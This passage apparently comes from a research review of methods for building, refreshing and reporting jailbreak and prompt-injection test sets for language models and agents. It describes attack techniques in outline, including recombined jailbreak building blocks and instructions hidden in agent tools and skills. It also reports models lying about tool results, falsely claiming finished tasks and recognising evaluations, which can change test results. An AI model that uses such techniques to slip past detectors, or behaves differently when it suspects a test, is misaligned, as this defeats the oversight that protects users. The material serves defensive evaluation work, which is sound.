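The old conversations were much worse at predicting failures in six categories involving tool use, such as lying about tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll reported errors about 37 times as large there as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably explain most of that ratio, since the average error across all their misalignment categories was 3.6-fold. Still, the weakness makes sense, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have two user messages or fewer, and few resemble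 the long tasks people now give to agents.

Outside evaluators can also use WildChat, but they usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared ordinary conversations with invented scenarios. Fifteen models from four developers answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 classified each reply as misaligned or not. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios meant to provoke deception, sabotage and other serious misconduct. The two rankings of these eleven models had a correlation of 0.97.

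The two sets of scores may agree because ordinary conversations are a good guide to serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll think both could instead reflect common faults, such as complying too readily or inventing facts. Both sets also followed a similar trend over time, which alone would produce some agreement. Where a test comes from may matter less for ranking models than for predicting how often they fail, but agreement between two tests is not evidence that either predicts rare, serious failures.

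### Tests that look like tests

Real conversations are also useful because models seldom mistake them for tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own work came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, and 5.1% of simulated ones. For six groups of traditional tests, including coding benchmarks, a mathematics exam and tests for scheming, the share was 98.9% to 100%. GPT-5.2 often recognized the tests from obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

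A model may recognise a test when asked without having thought about it during the task, so the researchers also looked for reasoning about oversight, such as how a grader would judge an answer. Such reasoning appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of the traditional tests, depending on the group of tests. In the two groups that tested alignment, the model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI reports elsewhere that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

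None of the traditional tests was a set of jailbreaks or prompt injections, and Challenging Prompts was not one of those tests. OpenAI says that many of its curated sets come from real traffic and avoid the problem, so the problem probably isn't why Challenging Prompts predicted less well than the random sample.

The figures suggest that how much of the original setting an attack set keeps matters. A model may well take an attack for real use if the whole conversation is copied with it, but may not if the same text is placed in an invented office with invented colleagues. Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer, because the model might comply on the grounds that nothing real is at stake.

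### A detector trained on last year's jailbreaks

OpenAI's data mostly cover ordinary use. The closest thing to a backtest for jailbreaks measures whether a detector, a program that screens messages before the model sees them, can recognise later attacks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023. They took about 900 of the jailbreaks from JailbreakHub and relabelled them by hand, because many of its entries were unsuitable for training a detector.

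Most of the other jailbreaks simulate daily use. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, favouring those with many votes or quickly rising votes. They attached a different harmful request to each.

A small Llama model was trained to detect jailbreaks on the first month of data and tested on the following nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. It still caught more than 94% by the end, so most of the popular jailbreaks evidently still resembled the early ones.

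Retraining the detector each week on its own labels for the latest messages raised the share of jailbreaks it caught over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, at one false alarm per thousand harmless messages. Retraining on human labels did no better. But the method needs enough human labels at the start. With only one week of them, and three false alarms allowed per thousand harmless messages, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, against 99.8% for a detector that kept receiving human labels.

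The design makes this task easier than real screening. The 3,000 simulated uses came from only 76 jailbreak texts, about 40 uses per text, so a text that the detector had processed one week often reappeared later with a new request attached. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to get around it.

The detector did far worse on attacks of a different kind. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated attack methods that were missing from their data, AutoDAN and GCG. Among the attacks that drew a harmful reply, the retrained detector caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG. Retraining the detector on its own labels can't help it catch attacks that it labels harmless.

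A second program caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. It starts from messages that drew a harmful reply, separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and checks whether the jailbreak also works with ten other harmful requests. Because it tests what an attack does, it doesn't need earlier examples. But it was worse than the first program on familiar attacks, missing 4.1% of the effective ones even when the researchers allowed ten false alarms per thousand.

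Of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed, 43% drew no harmful reply from the model behind it, so a missed jailbreak doesn't always mean that the model failed. The study is therefore better evidence about how much jailbreaks change than about how often they succeed.

### Noticing that an attack is new

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026), Qian, Cui and colleagues describe a program that examines a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm if no known method explains them. They used eleven attack methods, including automated search and human-written prompts, and hid one at a time.

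The program works from the target model's internal numbers for each prompt. For each known method k, it measures how far the prompt x lies from that method's typical prompts, and calculates p_k(x), roughly the share of stored prompts from the method that lie at least as far away. A small value means that the prompt would be unusual for method k. The program averages −log p_k over the last ten prompts and takes the smallest average across all known methods:

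C = min over k of the average of −log p_k(x).

The program raises an alarm when C stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. C is large only if every known method explains the recent prompts poorly, so a switch from one known method to another seldom causes an alarm.

In the main test, each stream switched from a known method to the hidden one after 500 prompts. The program detected the new method in 46% of streams, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected it in 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that used only one known method.

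The hidden methods that most resembled a known method were the hardest to detect. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between the detection rate and the distance from the nearest known method was 0.98. This is fairly reassuring for people who build attack sets, because a set of old attacks is most likely to cover the methods that a detection program misses.

Qian and colleagues then added each version to two existing jailbreak filters. After an alarm, every later prompt in the stream went to a stricter review. The combinations intercepted 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded than the filters alone did. One filter's interception rate rose from 39.7% to 47.1% with the first version and to 49.7% with the second. These figures assume the stricter review stops every harmful reply it is meant to stop.

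The tests used small open models, and the filter experiment used only Llama 2 7B, released in 2023. The streams contained only attacks, while a real service would have to find them among harmless messages from many users. Some of the known methods are newer than the hidden one, so hiding one method isn't a backtest. The results show how well a program notices a method it hasn't seen, but not how often attackers will invent such methods.

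### Forecasting what a determined attacker will do

None of these studies ranks sources of test cases by how well they predict a determined attacker's success. OpenAI's results measure how often one company's models fail in ordinary use. The jailbreak studies measure how well programs recognise attack methods that people have shared or published. An attacker who works on one model for weeks could succeed with an attack that appears in neither kind of data.

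Random sampling is particularly weak at predicting rare failures and jailbreaks. A sample of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, and any jailbreaks in it were written for the previous model and don't adapt to the new one. OpenAI itself describes simulation as a complement to red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack the model.

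The missing study would add an information cutoff and time-limited forecasts to the equal-effort comparison described earlier. Before a model's release, three teams with equal budgets would each build an attack set using only information available by a fixed date. One team would work from recorded attacks, one from theory and one by automated search on existing models. Each team would then run its set on the new model and, for each technique family, register the probability that skilled attackers will use it to break the model within, say, six months. The teams would also forecast the chance that a technique family none of them listed will work.

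After release, new attackers who had not seen the sets would try to break the model with fixed budgets. Paying them would let the organisers know how many attempts were made, which they can't learn from public reports. The organisers could then compare the scores of the three sets of forecasts. They should also score the forecast that whatever broke the last model will break this one, since OpenAI's simulation didn't beat the equivalent forecast overall.

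The developer would be tempted to fix any weaknesses the forecasts revealed, which would make good forecasts look wrong. To prevent this, the teams could test the final version and keep their forecasts sealed until the six months are over. They would still need to tell the developer about dangerous weaknesses early, because leaving those open to protect an experiment would be irresponsible. The organisers could leave the affected attack families out of the scoring for all three teams.

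The study would also need many forecasts. Suppose one source of attacks predicts correctly for 80% of technique families and another for 65%, and their errors are unrelated. At the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 140 scored families for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the 34 techniques in PIAtlas, it would need five model releases, or more if techniques tend to succeed or fail together. OpenAI's data cover four releases in about seven months, so several developers working together could collect enough forecasts in about a year.

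## Combining, refreshing and reporting attack sets

Until somebody runs such a study, evaluators can't know which source of attacks predicts best, so they have to combine several. They also have to keep each source's results separate, because the sources support different claims.

### Testing a new model on a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator has a new model, the model it will replace and a fixed budget. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

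1. Write down the claim that the test has to support, and the result that would count against it.
2. Replay old successful attacks on both models, with several tries each.
3. Pick some of those attacks at random and write variants that use the same technique in new words.
4. List what the new model can do that the old one couldn't, and write attacks from theory for each new ability.
5. Run a fresh adaptive search against the new model, with a limit on queries, money or hours.
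6. Run the new model on a sample of ordinary conversations.

How to divide the budget depends on what the test is meant to show. A developer checking whether an update has reintroduced old vulnerabilities can spend nearly all of it on replaying past attacks and variants of them. A company about to connect the model to its customers' email should spend most of it on searching for new attacks.

| Part of the test | Claim it supports | What counts against the claim |
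|---|---|---|
| Replay of old attacks | The known holes are still closed (regression) | Any success |
| Variants of old attacks | The fixes cover the techniques as well as the wording | Variants succeed more often than the originals |
| Attacks from theory | New abilities have not opened the weaknesses that theory predicts | Any success |
| Fresh adaptive search | An attacker with this budget will not get in (worst-case) | Any success |
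| Sample of ordinary use | Failures in use will be about this frequent (frequency) | A rate above the limit chosen in step 1 |

Variants matter because attackers often reuse an old weakness in a new form, as they did in 41% of the zero-days detected in 2022. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows how to produce variants in bulk. The researchers split known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as fictional framings, encodings and follow-up messages. They rewrote most of the blocks, because they expected developers to have patched the exact public wording, and then combined them. Of the more than 100 million possible combinations, they tried 1,000 random ones and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

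The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert's choices included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 random tries with no successes, which would be 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. All of the attacks were also static. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so a model can pass this test and still be vulnerable.

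Timm and colleagues saved money by screening each combination on a few requests first and dropping the ones that did badly. Running all 1,500 combinations on 360 requests and four models would have taken about 2.2 million prompts. With screening, the whole test took several hundred thousand, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Screening works for finding jailbreaks that succeed most of the time, but it would discard an attack that works once in fifty tries.

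A low-effort random sweep may also show which areas experts should attack. On the two models that failed, the expert's attacks did best in almost the same areas as the random ones (rank correlation 0.93). On the two models that resisted the attacks, the sweep didn't help identify where to use experts.

To create attacks based on a new ability, a tester can start from written rules and ask how somebody could use the ability to break them. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) took more than 300 categories of risk from over 60 policies and regulations. They turned these into 3,876 attack tasks for agents in simulated copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal. After each attack, a program checks whether the harmful action happened, for example whether money moved. The tester can then reset the service to the same starting state for the next model.

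Instructions hidden in an agent's tools, or in the packaged "skills" it loads, worked more often than those hidden in material such as emails. A set of only poisoned emails would have missed the more vulnerable routes. But Chen and colleagues spent more than 16,000 expert hours and $120,000 in API credits on the platform and its 6,682 tasks, of which 2,806 are harmless. That is about 2.4 hours per task, so most evaluators would do better to adapt an existing platform than to build one.

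### Keeping a set up to date

For every item, the tester should record the date it first worked, the exact model version it worked on, how many tries succeeded, and where it came from. The tester can use the dates to run a backtest later, and the source model to identify which comparisons would be unfair.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, doesn't test models that helped produce its attacks, since those attacks may work unusually well on them. After running the test described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) noticed that Qwen2.5-7B had been used to write the prompts for one attack and was also among the eight models tested, under a slightly different name. They kept the result because removing the attack would not have changed the model's grade. Next time, they plan to compare the list of models used to produce attacks with the list of models to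 be tested before testing begins.

Attacks that beat robust models deserve extra weight because they usually work on weaker models too, whereas attacks that beat weaker models rarely work on robust ones. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 make up 1.6% of the 2026 competition set. If a tester calculates a success rate for the attacks from each of the 13 source models and averages the 13 rates, those 44 attacks determine 7.7% of the score. This makes the score less stable, because a few attacks have so much influence.

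An attack that fails on every current model no longer helps to compare them. It costs money to run and makes all the models look safer. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attacks fail on every model. Of the other 100, 20 succeed against one model and 40 against another. The success rates are 2% and 4% with the 900 included and 20% and 40% without them. A tester might retire an attack from comparisons once it has failed on every model in two successive rounds, with several tries each time. The attack should stay in the regression set, because retraining can bring back an old weakness.

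An attack that works on every model doesn't distinguish between them either, but retiring it would be a mistake because it may be the most serious attack in the set. It will also begin to distinguish between models as soon as one of them resists it.

### How existing schemes renew their tests

Dziemian and colleagues hope to repeat their prompt-injection competition every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions partly because models increasingly resist known static attacks. Competitions also show how many scenarios have at least one successful attack. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 worked, but participants found attacks that worked in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate for every model, so a longer competition would probably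 have produced more. But results from different rounds will be hard to compare because the participants and scenarios change.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automated the renewal of attack sets. They started with 200 harmful requests, ran published attack programs against four small models, and pooled the resulting prompts. They then kept the 500 that worked on the most models. On ten models not used in the selection, these prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for 500 random prompts from the pool. To renew the set, a tester adds newer models or attacks and repeats the process. Ten models ranked in nearly the same order on a second set that shared no prompts with the first, with 4 of the 45 pairs reversed.

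Choosing the most effective prompts makes models harder to tell apart, because their scores are close together when most prompts break most models. Zhang and colleagues define separability as the share of pairs of models whose 95% intervals don't overlap. It was 71% for the most effective prompts and 84% for a set that took the best prompts for each request in turn. Another limitation is that the source models are small. Only 7% of the prompts worked on one hardened version of Llama, so a set built this way may be a poor test of the most robust models. Zhang and colleagues say that the method doesn't replace red-teaming.

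MLCommons keeps its attacks private and publishes new versions of its benchmark. Maple and colleagues gave 264 harmful requests to eight models with downloadable weights, first in plain form and then disguised with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, a "resilience gap" of 7.6 percentage points. In the earlier version 0.5, from October 2025, the gap was 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. Running both versions on a few of the same models would help separate changes in the test from changes in the models.

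The judge is a bigger problem, because it marked 37.9% of the safe replies as unsafe in a set that people had labelled. With that error rate, even a perfectly safe model would have scored 37.9%, about twice the reported average. The labelled replies must therefore have been harder to judge than the typical reply in the benchmark, and the judge's error rate on the benchmark is unknown. For three models, the judge also marked fewer replies as unsafe when the requests were disguised than when they were plain. Those models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have failed to decode the replies.

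New versions can also take longer than planned. In 2025, MLCommons expected to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026 and then update it regularly, but the results came out in October. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends continuous testing over one-off assessments. It also calls for studies of whether organisations that score well on security assessments have fewer incidents.

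### Who gets to see the attacks

If testers publish their attacks, other researchers can repeat the test and find mistakes in it. But developers can train on the attacks, and criminals can copy them. Maple and colleagues treat publication as irreversible and base each decision on the worst realistic harm. The main schemes have made different choices:

| Scheme | Who can see the attacks |
|---|---|
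| Prompt-injection competition | The public gets 95 attacks that worked on no closed model. Laboratories get the attacks on their own models and on open ones. The UK and US government institutes get everything. |
| Jailbreak Distillation | Anyone can generate a set with public attack programs. |
| MLCommons | Authorised auditors and researchers get access under controlled conditions. The public gets broad categories and pooled results. |
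| AI Security Leaderboard | The public gets general descriptions and shortened examples. Affected developers get full transcripts. |

A developer who receives a working attack ought to fix the weakness, so training on the test is sometimes acceptable. The evaluator can give the developer the attacks that work and write new variants to replace them.

An evaluator can randomly split the attacks in each technique family into a public half and a private half to help detect whether developers train on the public ones. If a later model resists the public half much better than the private half, its developer has probably trained on the public attacks or close copies of them.

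But private items may not stay private, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers sends the developer every prompt. This is one reason MLCommons tested only models with downloadable weights, which left out the closed models that many people use. Recombining building blocks gives some protection without secrecy, because a developer who has seen 1,500 combinations can't memorise the other 100 million. The developer could train a model to recognise the building blocks, but that would make it more robust to the whole family of attacks.

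Secrecy also makes a test harder to check. One of MLCommons's member organisations has reviewed the attack programs, but reviewers from outside the consortium would give readers more reason to trust the results.

People who find jailbreaks outside these schemes often have nowhere to report them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report them. The two companies' programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks forbid researchers from publishing without permission, even after the jailbreak is fixed, and it is unclear whether researchers may warn other developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) evidence of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected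 developers and governments at once and let researchers publish after a limited delay. The clearinghouse could also supply evaluators with attacks that now stay hidden.

### A worked report

Suppose an evaluator follows the procedure above but has no access to ordinary conversations. Each old attack, variant and theory-based attack gets five tries and counts as a success if at least one try works. The search program may send up to 500 queries in each of 25 scenarios, which the evaluator draws at random from a longer list of tasks planned for the model. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, which work well for small counts and which Timm and colleagues also use.

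| Test | Successes | 95% interval | Sentence the result justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 0.1% to 1.8% | "Two of the 400 known attacks still work, and the other 398 failed five times each." |
| Variants | 12 of 200 (6%) | 3.5% to 10.2% | "New wordings worked far more often than the originals, so some fixes probably cover only the old wording." |
| Attacks from theory | 10 of 200 (5%) | 2.7% to 9.0% | "Ten attacks that rely on the model's new abilities work, so these abilities have created new weaknesses." |
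| Fresh search | 9 of 25 (36%) | 20% to 55% | "An attacker with our search program and 500 queries per task could probably break between a fifth and just over half of the planned tasks." |

The interval for the old attacks matters least, because the regression claim covers only the attacks on the list and the evaluator tried them all. The two successes are enough to make that claim false. Some of the other 398 attacks may still work occasionally, since an attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row.

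The interval for the variants assumes that they are independent. If the evaluator wrote four variants of each of 50 attacks, and results within each group of four had a correlation of 0.3, the 200 variants would be equivalent to about 105 independent ones. The interval would widen to roughly 3% to 12%.

The average for the theory-based attacks could hide a serious weakness. Suppose the evaluator wrote 40 attacks for each of five new abilities, and all ten successes involved the same ability. The success rate for that ability would be 25%, with an interval of 14% to 40%. The rate for each of the other four would be 0%, with an upper bound of about 9%.

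Pooling all four results gives 33 successes out of 825, or 4.0%, with an interval of 2.9% to 5.6%. This average is meaningless despite its narrow interval, and it doesn't show that the model resists 96% of attacks. It combines attacks that got five tries with scenarios that got up to 500, and it depends heavily on how many old attacks the evaluator had stored. With 4,000 old attacks and the same 0.5% success rate, the pooled figure would fall to 1.2% for the same model.

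The report should also state that the evaluator didn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The evaluator can claim an improvement over the old model only if the old model went through the same tests, including a fresh search for attacks with the same budget.

### Warning signs in other people's reports

Some omissions should make a reader doubt a report's conclusions:

- The report gives no dates or exact model versions. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and Grok 4.5 two weeks later. The number of universal jailbreaks for biology that the expert's choices produced fell from ten to none, but the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose. A result for "Grok" could be wrong for either version.
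- The report doesn't state the attacker's budget. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5. For the two strongest models, it would cost at least $14,000, if one exists. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, against ten minutes for other harmful content, so the budget may need to be stated for each type of harm.
- The report gives only one pooled ASR. The average resilience gap of 7.6 points in the MLCommons results combines a gap of about 21 points for the three smaller models with negative gaps for three of the larger ones. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) suggests publishing the ASR for each family of attack strategies with every model release. Xu and colleagues also want to know how consistently an attack works from run to run, which an ASR alone doesn't show.
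- All the attacks come from successes against weak models. A robust model will probably pass such a test even if a skilled attacker could break it.
- The tester tried each attack only once, or in only one form. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that even the best setting of an attack method missed some harmful requests that other settings got through. A developer who fixes only the setting in the report may leave those open.
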